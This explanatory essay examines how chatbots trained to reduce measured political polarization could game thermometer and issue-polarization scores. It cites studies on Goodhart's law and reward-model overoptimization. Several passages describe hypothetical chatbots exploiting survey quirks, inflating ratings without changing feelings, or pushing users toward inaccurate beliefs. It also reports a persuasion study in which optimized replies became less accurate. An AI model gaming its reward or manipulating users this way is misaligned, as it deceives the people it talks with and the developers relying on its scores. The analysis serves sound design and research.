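# How chatbots rewarded for measured depolarization could game the measure

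## What would it mean to reward a chatbot for reducing polarization?

Political polarization is the division of a public into camps that hold opposed views, dislike each other, or both. Researchers have run experiments in which people discuss politics with chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. Participants answer the same survey questions before and after the conversation, and their polarization scores often fall. A developer could then train a chatbot by rewarding it for lowering these scores. A chatbot trained this way might learn to change people's survey answers without reducing the division itself.

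In one training conversation, a Democratic voter in the United States might rate the Democratic Party at 80 and the Republican Party at 20, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The voter talks with a chatbot about immigration for ten minutes, then rates the parties again, at 78 and 30. The gap between the two ratings has shrunk from 60 points to 48. The developer's software records the 12-point reduction as the reward for the conversation, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give similar replies. Over many thousands of conversations, training shifts the chatbot toward whatever kinds of replies narrow the gap.

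The 0-to-100 question is a feeling thermometer, and the gap is a standard measure of affective polarization: how much warmer people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe this two-party version as the instrument's simplest form. If *w* stands for warmth, the gap *A* and the reward *R* are:

$$A = w_{own} - w_{other}, \qquad R = A_{before} - A_{after}$$

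The fall *R* is an example of measured depolarization, which is any fall in a polarization score that researchers compute from survey answers before and after a conversation. Two of the voter's 12 points came from cooling toward the Democrats, and the formula counts them the same as points from warming toward the Republicans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that defied partisans' expectations, found that the gap could narrow because people felt less attached to their own party or because they felt warmer toward the other one.

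Issue polarization is how far apart people's positions on a policy are, or how far those positions lie from the midpoint of the scale. A developer who wanted to score each conversation separately would probably use the user's own distance from the midpoint, because a conversation has only one user and the first definition requires comparing people. Perceived issue polarization is how far apart people believe the two sides are. In the experiment on partisan expectations, affective and perceived issue polarization both fell while participants' own positions barely moved, so a chatbot could do well on some of these measures without improving the others.

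### Why the reward would be a proxy

In machine learning, a reward is the number a model is trained to increase. A developer can't directly measure how divided a country is, so it would calculate the reward from survey answers, which serve as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for polarization.

But few people would fill in a questionnaire before and after every chat. Even one-click feedback is scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a language model partly on users' "love" reactions, which only about 0.1% of the model's messages received. The usual solution is a reward model, a separate model that learns from the conversations that have a score to predict the score for others. Developers then use its predictions to train the chatbot or select its replies. Most commercial chatbots went through a version of this, in which the reward model predicts which of two replies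 a human rater would prefer. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest the same approach for surveys, with a model that learns from a sparse set of answers and predicts everyone else's.

That puts two proxies between the chatbot and the goal. The reward model's prediction stands in for the survey answer, and the survey answer stands in for how the person feels and will behave toward the other side. Either proxy can be inaccurate, and a chatbot could exploit a flaw in the reward model by writing replies that score well but wouldn't affect any real respondent the way the model predicts.

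Goodhart's law says that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what people chose it to track. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a platform that promotes posts approved of by both left and right, hoping to improve political discussion. The platform ends up promoting puppy videos, which raise approval across the divide but leave its politics as bad as before. A proxy can still be useful for a long time before it fails. Ovadya and Thorburn grant that clicks and shares are often an effective guide to what people want, though they also encourage misleading or outrageous content.

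### Where the idea came from

The proposal developed in work on recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products each user sees. An early version, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2018), treated polarization as the variability of predicted ratings across users and built what it called social objective functions around that measure. It treated very high variability as conflict and very low variability as sameness, so its method could push polarization up as well as down. The simple reward *R* instead increases with every further point of convergence unless the developer adds a limit.

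*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) focused on people's feelings about each other rather than their ratings of items. It recommended that platforms continuously monitor measures such as the feeling thermometer and use them to evaluate product features, and said that engineers might eventually have to include polarization measures in the algorithm's objective. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray observed that pushing people toward extreme positions is the easiest way to get them engaged in politics. An algorithm that optimizes engagement may therefore learn to promote division unless its objective penalizes it, which was part of the reasoning for including polarization measures.

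Stray also doubted that any specific remedy proposed at the time would work, because as far as outsiders knew nobody had tried one at scale, and what works in the United States might not work in Azerbaijan. Stray therefore argued for measuring outcomes first and using the measurements to guide the design. Stray told Hendrix that the end point was a set of models that predict how particular content will polarize or depolarize particular people, and a system that optimizes for the prediction. Stray called this "kind of a scary thought" but defended it because education and public health also aim to influence people. A later version of the abstract of *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* is more guarded and includes the caveat that any metric may have harmful consequences once it becomes an optimization target.

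As Ovadya and Thorburn describe Stray's suggestion, the platform shows users a short thermometer survey, links each answer to the items the user saw shortly before, and credits the items after which the gap tends to shrink. This is very close to the chatbot loop, where a chatbot's replies would replace the posts and little else would have to change.

Stray cited an experiment in which people followed news sources from the opposing side for a month, and affective polarization fell by about one point. It had been rising in the United States by roughly half a point a year. The 12 points in the example above are large by comparison. If true effects are often as small as one point, much of the reward from any one conversation would come from random variation in how the person answered, and small systematic distortions could be about as large as the true effect.

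Stray's aim was also broader than improving thermometer ratings. He drew it from conflict transformation, a school of peacebuilding that treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change and tries to make it more constructive. Two people can still disagree after a good argument but respect each other more. A warmer rating of the other party is some evidence that conflict has become more constructive, but it captures only part of that change.

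#### A survey construct as a ranking rule

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) built a working system. They argued that feed algorithms optimize clicks and likes because those are abundant, while surveys are too sparse to build an objective on, and that engagement can work against the social outcome one cares about. They wanted the value being optimized to be explicit and adjustable, so they used anti-democratic attitudes, a construct that political scientists had already used in a large study. It has eight components, including dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general.

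Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts on each component, from 1 to 3, according to how strongly the post would promote that attitude in its audience. The ratings add up to a score between 8 and 24, which the feed uses to sort posts. To rate posts at scale, the team gave the same coding scheme to the language model GPT-4, whose scores correlated with the human ones at 0.75.

In an experiment with 1,380 American partisans, a feed that moved high-scoring posts to the bottom reduced partisan animosity by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with an ordinary engagement-based feed. The effect was the same size in a second experiment, with 558 people, that used GPT-4's scores in place of the human ones. Participants' engagement and their ratings of the experience did not fall.

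The ranking rule in these experiments scored the text of posts and never used the outcome, which was readers' thermometer ratings. Because the feed wasn't optimized for those ratings, the change in them is fairly good evidence that it affected readers. If a chatbot were trained on the ratings, a change in them would no longer be good evidence of that, and checking the chatbot's effect would require a held-out measure, an outcome never used in training.

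#### Approval across the divide

Ovadya and Thorburn's bridging systems instead reward what increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. They want such systems because those that reward attention have, in their phrase, a "bias toward division". Their most promising signal is diverse approval, where an item scores well if people who normally disagree with each other approve of it.

The best-known case is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. As Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out, the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as a sum:

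$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here *μ* is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is that user's generosity as a rater. The product *f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>* measures how well the note's slant fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining approval goes into *i<sub>n</sub>*, the note's helpfulness score. The product term accounts for most of the approval of a note that only one side likes, so a note needs approval from several sides to get a high *i<sub>n</sub>*.

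Li and colleagues propose to train language models on this score. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft note, and the system would compute the expected *i<sub>n</sub>* from those predictions and use it as the reward. They want more notes, written faster, without losing the trust that comes from having human raters decide which notes appear. They expect the naive version to go wrong because the model would quickly find a "safe, bland optimum".

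Ovadya and Thorburn see the same danger. They deny that bridging means bringing everyone to a uniform centre, and their open questions include what "bridging-bait", the counterpart of clickbait, would look like. Some critics object to the goal itself, as in Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* reports modest but real benefits from alternative feed algorithms across three platforms.

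Peacebuilders have since turned to chatbots. In *Designed to Agree*, Slachmuijlder, an adviser at the organisation Search for Common Ground, argues that the open question is which chatbot designs to "reward, require, or restrict". Slachmuijlder means reward in the ordinary sense, but the idea extends easily to the technical sense, in which a chatbot is trained to maximise a score.

### Studying, monitoring and training

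Much of the disagreement about depolarization scores goes away once people specify how they intend to use them. Researchers who study an intervention decide how the chatbot will behave before they measure the score. In the experiment on partisan expectations, researchers presented the chatbot as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and as agreeing or disagreeing with the participant, then compared the results. The chatbot's replies did not depend on earlier participants' survey answers.

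Monitoring a product for its effect on polarization is closer to rewarding it. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish metrics, which a company watches over time and uses to compare versions of a product, from signals, which go into the objective that the algorithm optimizes. A team that ships whichever of two versions has the better thermometer results is already selecting on the thermometer, though only between two candidates. Benchmarks can become targets in the same way. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy questions with language models for about ten minutes each, and compared the spread of their beliefs before and after to evaluate the models' influence. If developers started using the result to choose which model to release, that spread would become a mild target.

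Training on the score puts far more pressure on the measure, because training repeatedly selects among an enormous range of possible replies. Suppose that a certain friendly closing line makes people round their second rating of the other party up by three points, without changing how they feel. In a study, the line adds three points of error to the conversations where it happens to occur. In monitoring, it might tip the choice between two versions that are otherwise about equal. In training, it adds three points to the reward every time, so the updates favour it until it appears in nearly every conversation. Because the same flaw in the survey question can have a much larger effect in training, a measure that has worked well in experiments may not work as a training reward.

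### The nearest existing cases

Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no chatbot that was rewarded in training for measured depolarization among its users. A company could have built one without publishing anything about it, but there is no public record to learn from.

The closest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), aimed to make chatbots more persuasive. British adults stated how far they agreed with a political claim, talked with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position, and stated their agreement again. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. With open-source chatbots, this method increased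 the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the researchers had not asked for inaccuracy.

The same procedure could reward depolarization if its target were changed from "moved toward the assigned position" to "narrowed the gap between the parties." The optimization pressure was fairly light, because the reward model only selected among a dozen or so replies and did not retrain the chatbot that wrote them. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of how far full training would go.

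Other work supplies single pieces of the loop:

- In *Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles* (2024), the reward is literally the change in a stated preference from before a chatbot's message to after it. The respondents are simulated, and the subject is electric cars.
- Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained one recommender to polarize simulated users and another to depolarize them. Sparr presents both as manipulation.
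- *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) does train a chatbot for political balance, but an AI judge scores the replies and no user's attitude enters the reward. An unhelpful reply earns nothing, a rule its designers added to stop the model from sitting on the fence.
- Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, trained a model to make news articles more engaging without making them more slanted. Here too the polarization score belongs to the text, and readers' attitudes play no part in it.

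For now, claims about a chatbot trained on measured depolarization are inferences from experiments with prompted chatbots, models trained on other rewards, social media feeds, and simulations. The experiments with prompted chatbots show that the scores can change in a short conversation. Evidence about how optimization affects a score has to come from systems with a different target, such as user approval or persuasion, and each inference from those systems to depolarization needs its own argument.

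## Which changes in people's answers would count as success?

The usual formulas for rewarding depolarization give the same credit to changes that most people would judge very differently. Take again a voter who rates their own party at 80 and the other party at 20, a thermometer gap of 60. The gap falls to 50, for a reward of 10 points, whether the voter warms to the other party (80 and 30), cools toward their own (70 and 20), or cools toward both (60 and 10).

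Some cooling toward one's own party may be healthy. A voter who rates it at 90 might hold its politicians to account more readily than one who rates it at 100. But people who worry about polarization mostly worry about hostility between the two sides, and someone whose rating of their own party falls to 70 while their rating of the other party stays at 20 feels as cold toward opponents as before.

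### Scores for policy positions

Issue polarization has several formulas of its own. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the position of person *i* on a scale with midpoint *m*, let *n* be the number of people, and let a bar mark an average. The mean distance from the midpoint *D*, the gap between the averages of two groups *G*, and the variance *V* are:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - m|, \qquad G = |\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

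Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question about immigration on a 7-point scale, where 1 means far less and 7 means far more. Everyone in one group starts at 2 and everyone in the other at 6. After talking with a chatbot, both groups might move one point toward each other, or the first group might move to 4 while the second stays at 6.

| | Start | Both groups moderate | One group moves |
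|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 2 and 6 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
| Gap between groups (*G*) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean distance from 4 (*D*) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance (*V*) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall mean | 4 | 4 | 5 |

All three scores rate the two outcomes as equally good. Yet when only one group moves, the public as a whole has shifted toward more immigration, and only the overall mean shows it. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) points out that variance does not change when the mean opinion shifts, so it is the same for groups at 4 and 6 as for groups at 3 and 5. The distance from the midpoint does change with larger shifts. Groups at 5 and 7 would have the same gap and variance but a mean distance of 2.

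A chatbot could end up moving only one side even if its design had no political bias. If one party's supporters happened to be easier to move, most of the reward would come from moving them, and training would favour whatever replies worked on them. The scores would look the same as if both sides had compromised. A developer could catch this by reporting each group's movement separately.

Variance also falls when people cluster more tightly, although tighter clusters should count as more polarization, as *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) notes in proposing a replacement. Suppose one camp is spread evenly over positions 1, 2 and 3, and an equally large camp over 5, 6 and 7. If everyone adopts their camp's average view, the public splits into two blocks at 2 and 6. The variance drops from 4.67 to 4, so a chatbot that taught each side to think alike would earn a reward, even though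 *D* and *G* would stay the same.

Opinion researchers also use Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which measures how clearly opinions fall into two clumps. Musco and colleagues compare six people spread evenly from −1 to 1 with two blocks of three at −0.5 and 0.5. The evenly spread group has the larger variance, but the two blocks have the higher bimodality, 1 against 0.58. They prefer measures of this kind because such measures seem closer to what people perceive as polarization. But the coefficient ignores absolute distance. Two equal blocks score 1 whether they stand at 2 and 6 or at 3 and 5, so a chatbot rewarded for lowering bimodality would get no reward for either outcome in the table. Whether 3 and 5 is an improvement on 2 and 6 depends on what the developer thinks is wrong with polarization.

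Small details of a formula can matter too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* measured distance from the midpoint of a 0-to-100 scale, but counted any movement toward the opposite end as moderation. Someone who goes from 60 to 40 is as far from the midpoint as before, yet the formula records 20 points of moderation. This hardly matters in an experiment where participants' positions barely moved. If the formula were used as a training reward, though, the largest reward would go to converting people from one extreme to the other.

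### An experiment that separates the components

The same experiment is the most useful test of these scores so far, because the researchers reported the parts of each score as well as the total. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote their view of it. A language model summarized the view, and participants corrected the summary if necessary. They rated how strongly they agreed with the summary and how strongly they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 and repeated the ratings.

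Each participant was randomly assigned one of four chatbots: own-party or other-party, agreeing or disagreeing. The researchers used the agreeing own-party chatbot as the baseline because people mostly discuss politics with allies who share their views. The effects below are differences from a pleasant chat with an ally. Because every participant talked with a chatbot, the effects can't show how any version compares with no conversation.

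On average, participants began by rating their own side at 74 and the other side at 27. This leaves about as much room for the first rating to fall as for the second to rise, and the experiment produced changes of both kinds:

- **The agreeing other-party chatbot** narrowed the thermometer gap by 5.29 points. Participants felt 4.27 points warmer toward the other side and 1.03 points cooler toward their own, so cooling supplied about a fifth of the total.
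- **The disagreeing own-party chatbot** narrowed the gap by 3.12 points, of which 2.28 came from cooler feelings toward the participant's own side.
- **The disagreeing other-party chatbot** narrowed the gap by 3.02 points, mainly because participants felt 2.28 points warmer toward the other side.

A developer who rewarded the gap would have judged the two disagreeing chatbots almost equally good, even though one mainly cooled people toward their allies and the other mainly warmed them toward their opponents. However, the effect of the disagreeing other-party chatbot disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified its stance. They suspect their instruction to keep the chatbot civil partly explains this.

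The disagreeing own-party chatbot reduced affective and perceived issue polarization among Democrats but had no statistically significant effect among Republicans. The agreeing other-party chatbot worked in both parties. Averages across all participants don't show this kind of difference, or which group moved in the table above.

Participants' own positions stayed about as extreme as before, but they saw the parties' positions differently. Perceived issue polarization fell by 9.64 points, from a starting average of 49.5, after a chat with the agreeing other-party chatbot. It fell by 4.62 points after a chat with the disagreeing own-party chatbot, largely because participants came to see their own party as further from themselves.

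At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. The differences in affective polarization had shrunk to between 0.6 and 1.7 points, and none was statistically significant. Perceived issue polarization was still 3.58 points lower among people who had talked with the agreeing other-party chatbot, but this result was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The only effect that clearly lasted was that people who had talked with the disagreeing own-party chatbot still saw their own party as 3.89 points further from their own position. This is an odd result for a depolarization programme, though it might make people see their party as less uniform.

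Participants enjoyed the more depolarizing conversations less. On a 5-point scale, their satisfaction was 0.28 points lower with the agreeing other-party chatbot than with the agreeing own-party one, and 0.80 points lower with the disagreeing own-party one. They also trusted AI less afterwards. If a company rewarded both satisfaction and a narrower gap, the two goals would conflict, at least for chatbots like these.

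Participants who had talked with an other-party chatbot were also less willing to discuss politics again than those in the baseline group. This doesn't show that the conversations put anyone off their opponents, because the question was about future discussions with the group that the chatbot represented. People in the baseline group were thinking about talking to their own side, which most partisans prefer anyway.

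#### Counting only warmth toward opponents

Dropping the own-party rating from the score would avoid rewarding colder feelings toward allies. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) used warmth toward the other party as its main measure of feeling. In one of its five studies, 500 partisans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, and their warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points. In another, Democrats who had talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.1 for those who had played the video game *Space Invaders*. Those who had debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot gave an average rating of 17.0, so a pleasant chat with a machine was evidently not enough to produce the difference.

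By this measure, the disagreeing own-party chatbot from the earlier experiment would have scored less than a point, because most of its effect came from people cooling toward their own party. But scoring only warmth toward opponents creates a different loophole. Someone who goes from rating their own party 80 and the other party 20 to rating them 90 and 30 scores the full 10 points, although the gap hasn't changed. A chatbot that put people in a generous mood might raise every rating they gave. It would be safer to record both ratings and reward a rise in warmth toward opponents only when people's rating of their own party stays roughly the same.

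### When a smaller perceived gap is a mistake

Perceived issue polarization differs from the other scores because it has a right answer, which is the actual distance between the parties on an issue. A person can guess too high or too low. A score that rewards every reduction would therefore also reward a chatbot for pushing someone's guess below the actual distance.

The other-party chatbot that agreed with participants shows how this could happen. It led them to see the other party as 11.3 points closer to their own position. But a single Republican who agrees with a Democrat about abortion or guns is weak evidence about Republicans in general, and this one was a chatbot following instructions. Participants rated the chatbots that defied expectations as less representative of their parties. The researchers could not check whether participants' new guesses were more accurate, because each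 person rated a statement of their own.

Lira Luttges and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans the same six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, with answers from 1 to 5, and had each person guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. They could then check the guesses against the real answers. Democrats guessed far too low: they thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican was moderately in favour. Republicans were much closer to the truth about Democrats. After the ten-minute conversation, guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on average, and Democrats, who had more to correct, improved more.

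The chatbots exaggerated the difference between the parties. When the researchers asked them the six questions, the Republican chatbot averaged 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic chatbot averaged 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15. Lira Luttges and colleagues explain that the Republican chatbot still helped because Democrats' own guesses had been even further off. An inaccurate chatbot can therefore improve the accuracy of people whose guesses are worse, but a person who already had a good picture of Republicans could have learned something false from it.

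A reward for accuracy would stop increasing once the user's guess was right. But it would require reliable data on what each party's supporters think about whatever the user brings up, and nobody has such data for most topics in an open conversation.

### Calmer discussion and wider disagreement

Feelings and positions can also move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum, posted before and after ChatGPT's release. The study scored each comment's political slant by comparing its words and phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021, and also scored how toxic and hostile the comment was.

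After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. The comments also became more polite, with average toxicity falling by as much as the difference between a middling comment and one near the bottom fifth of the toxicity range.

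Wang and colleagues attribute the wider disagreement to comments that people had probably written with AI help. These comments tended to echo the post they replied to, which reinforced the shared view when the writer and the original poster were on the same side and, to a lesser extent, softened the disagreement when they were on opposite sides. Hostility fell both in these comments and in those that people had probably written themselves.

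This evidence comes from a forum and is less direct than an experiment. The researchers could only estimate which comments involved AI, and other events might have affected the forum at the same time, although they tested whether the 2022 midterm elections explained the result and found no sign that they did. They also measured affective polarization by the tone of the text. A person can write a courteous comment about people they despise, so these users' thermometer ratings might not have changed.

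Still, a developer who measured hostility would have concluded that AI was easing polarization on the forum, while one who measured slant would have concluded that AI was worsening it. Combining the two into one score wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the developer would have to choose the weights, and so decide how much extra disagreement to accept in exchange for politeness. Someone who thinks democracies need strong disagreement might accept quite a lot.

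### What a thermometer rating refers to

Even a developer who cares only about feelings has to decide which feelings, and toward whom. The thermometer gap became the most common measure largely because it needs only two questions, which the main American election survey has included for decades. Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, explain that respondents may have different people in mind when they rate "the Republican Party". They cite an experiment by Druckman and Levendusky, who varied whether people rated a party, its politicians or its voters. People felt warmer toward the other party's voters than toward the party itself or its politicians. Standard ratings may therefore reflect feelings about politicians more than feelings about fellow citizens.

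A chatbot could exploit this ambiguity to raise the score without changing any feelings. Suppose a Democrat would rate Republican politicians at 10 and Republican voters at 35, and at first thinks of politicians when asked about "Republicans". After talking with a chatbot that plays a friendly Republican neighbour, the Democrat thinks of neighbours instead. The rating could rise by as much as 25 points although the Democrat feels the same about both groups. No study has tested whether this happens in chatbot experiments, but asking about a precisely named group, such as "ordinary people who vote Republican", would make it less likely.

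Campos and Federico also argue that a single warm-to-cold rating misses much of what divides partisans. They built a nine-question scale with three parts:

- **Othering** is the belief that the two parties' supporters are fundamentally different kinds of people.
- **Aversion** is disliking the other side and avoiding its members.
- **Moralization** is the sense that one's own party loyalty expresses fundamental values.

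The three parts were correlated but related differently to outcomes such as support for political violence. A thermometer mostly measures the dislike in aversion. A chatbot might make opponents seem more likeable while users remain convinced that those opponents are a different kind of person, and the thermometer would record only the warmer feelings.

*Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that other seemingly innocuous choices can also yield substantially different results. Its examples include whether people rate ordinary voters or committed activists, and whether they answer to an interviewer or alone. In countries with many parties, researchers must also decide which parties count as the other side. Some subtract the average rating of all other parties, while others leave out a party's usual coalition partners, so the same conversation could earn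 a chatbot different rewards under the two rules.

### Does lower animosity bring the benefits people want?

People who want less animosity usually have further goals, such as getting citizens to treat each other fairly and accept losing an election. There is fairly good evidence that warmer feelings lead to fairer treatment. The largest test is *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024), which selected 25 treatments from 252 ideas collected from researchers and practitioners and tried them on 32,059 American partisans. The treatments included videos, short articles, a quiz, and a chatbot that corrected people's guesses about where the parties stood. Twenty-three of them reduced animosity, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale.

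As a check on the thermometer, participants also received 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. Those who saw no treatment gave 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. Treatments that raised thermometer ratings more also tended to raise gifts more (the correlation between the two effects was 0.83). This links the ratings to a choice that cost people money, though the stakes were small.

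Lira Luttges and colleagues found a change in behaviour after a chatbot conversation. They offered 1,069 partisans a choice between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes. Participants had to do whichever they chose. Among those who had just talked with a chatbot representing the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

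The link to democratic attitudes is much weaker. Voelkel and colleagues also measured support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat, and support for violence against the other party's supporters. Only six treatments reduced the former and only five the latter. The researchers then examined whether the treatments that did most to reduce animosity also did most to improve other attitudes:

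| Other outcome | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 |
| Avoidance of the other party's supporters | 0.71 |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

Training a chatbot to reduce animosity would be much like picking the best of the 25 treatments by their animosity scores alone. Judging by the correlations in the table, such a chatbot would probably also make people more trusting and less inclined to avoid their opponents, but have little or no effect on their support for violence. These correlations are rough because each rests on only 25 treatments. A correlation of 0.25, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6.

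Some treatments reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices, which the averages don't show. In one, participants read that the news media profit from division and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict. It reduced animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest effect in the study. In another, participants wrote about a member of the other party whom they liked. A chatbot could easily deliver either treatment, and a reward based on the thermometer would encourage it to. Voelkel and colleagues found that the increases came from different political groups depending on the treatment, and they doubt that a single mechanism explains them all.

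The chatbot experiment on partisan expectations found no effect on support for violence or undemocratic practices either. Most participants had rejected both from the start, rarely answering above 20 out of 100, so there was little room for improvement.

All of these results come from the United States, and the link may be stronger elsewhere. A survey experiment described by the University of Bergen tested the link directly in nine democracies, with about 18,000 participants. The researchers told a third of the participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common, and had them list at least three similarities. In six of the countries, including the United States, warmth toward supporters of the least-liked party rose by roughly 3 to 10 points. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, participants also became less willing to discriminate against those supporters, and either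 more supportive of democratic rights or more open to compromise.

In the United States, by contrast, warmth rose by about three points, which could have been due to chance, and the other attitudes did not change. In Italy warmth rose too, but several other answers moved in the wrong direction. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that polarization in the United States may be too high for an experiment to reduce. That explanation fits poorly with the megastudy, where nearly every treatment reduced animosity among Americans. It seems more likely that Americans can feel warmer toward their opponents without changing their minds about democratic rules.

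The results from the other countries also leave some doubt about the cause. Listing what they share with opponents might directly strengthen people's support for those opponents' rights, whether or not it makes people like them more. If so, a chatbot that raised warmth in another way, such as through humour or flattery, might not bring the same benefits even in Britain or Poland. A developer who wanted to protect democratic norms would have to measure them separately from warmth in each country, because a rise in warmth would not be enough to show that the norms had improved.

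## What does training do to a score of this kind?

Training selects replies for their scores, so it favours whatever raises a score, including errors in the measurement. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect a depolarization reward, though some do much more damage than others.

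### Four ways the score and the goal can separate

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Some people rate the other party a few points higher the second time because their mood has improved or they can't remember their first answer. If a developer ranks replies by the change in ratings that followed, the top scores will reflect luck as well as any real effect, so the true effects of those replies will tend to be smaller than their scores.

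A simple case shows by how much. Let a reply's score *S* be the sum of its true effect *T* and an independent error *ε*, where both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The expected true effect of a reply that scores *s* is:

$$S = T + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\, s$$

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so a reply that scores 2 has an expected true effect of 1, with the other point due to luck. A more general version of the formula appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers optimize against reward models.

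With survey answers the fraction could be far smaller. Suppose the true effects of different replies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the error in a single conversation has a standard deviation of 10 points. The fraction is then 1/101, and a reply that beats the average by 20 points has an expected true advantage of only 0.2 points. Averaging over 100 conversations with similar replies cuts the error's standard deviation to 1 point and brings the fraction back to one half. More data therefore solves much of the problem if the errors are random. It doesn't help with an error that the reply causes, as when the friendly closing line makes people round their second rating up, because that error is the same every time.

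When the errors are normally distributed, a reply with a higher score is still likely to be better, but the developer will overestimate how good it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on how common very large errors are. With normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true effects, that correlation can become negative, and stricter selection then makes the outcome worse. For such cases, they suggest a rule of thumb that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half of the options. Picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Picking the best of 12 replies would require about 0.997 by the same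 formula, far more than anyone expects of a survey question.

Thermometer ratings only run from 0 to 100, which limits their errors, but rare large errors can cause the same trouble. Suppose that 2 replies in 100 have an average true effect but lead people to misread the second questionnaire, and that this misreading adds 40 points to the score. A developer who keeps the top 20 replies gets these two along with 18 that mostly worked well, but one who keeps only the top 2 gets just the confusing ones.

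#### Replies unlike any in the data

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A reward model might learn from ordinary conversations that people warm to the other party when the chatbot concedes a point. Training could then produce a chatbot that concedes something in every sentence. Nobody in the data read such replies, so the reward model would be extrapolating, and real users might find them absurd.

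The meaning of the score can also change at the extremes. When a voter's thermometer gap falls from 60 to 40, they have probably become less hostile. If the gap falls to zero, they may have stopped seeing any difference between the parties, or stopped caring about politics.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows this kind of failure under controlled conditions. One reward model stood in for the true goal, and other reward models learned from its judgements. The researchers then optimized language models against the copies. The true score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Independent normal error in the copies can't explain the fall, because with that alone a higher score from a copy always means a higher expected true score. The study attributes the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder. Penalizing the language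 model for straying from its original behaviour helped about as much as stopping the training early.

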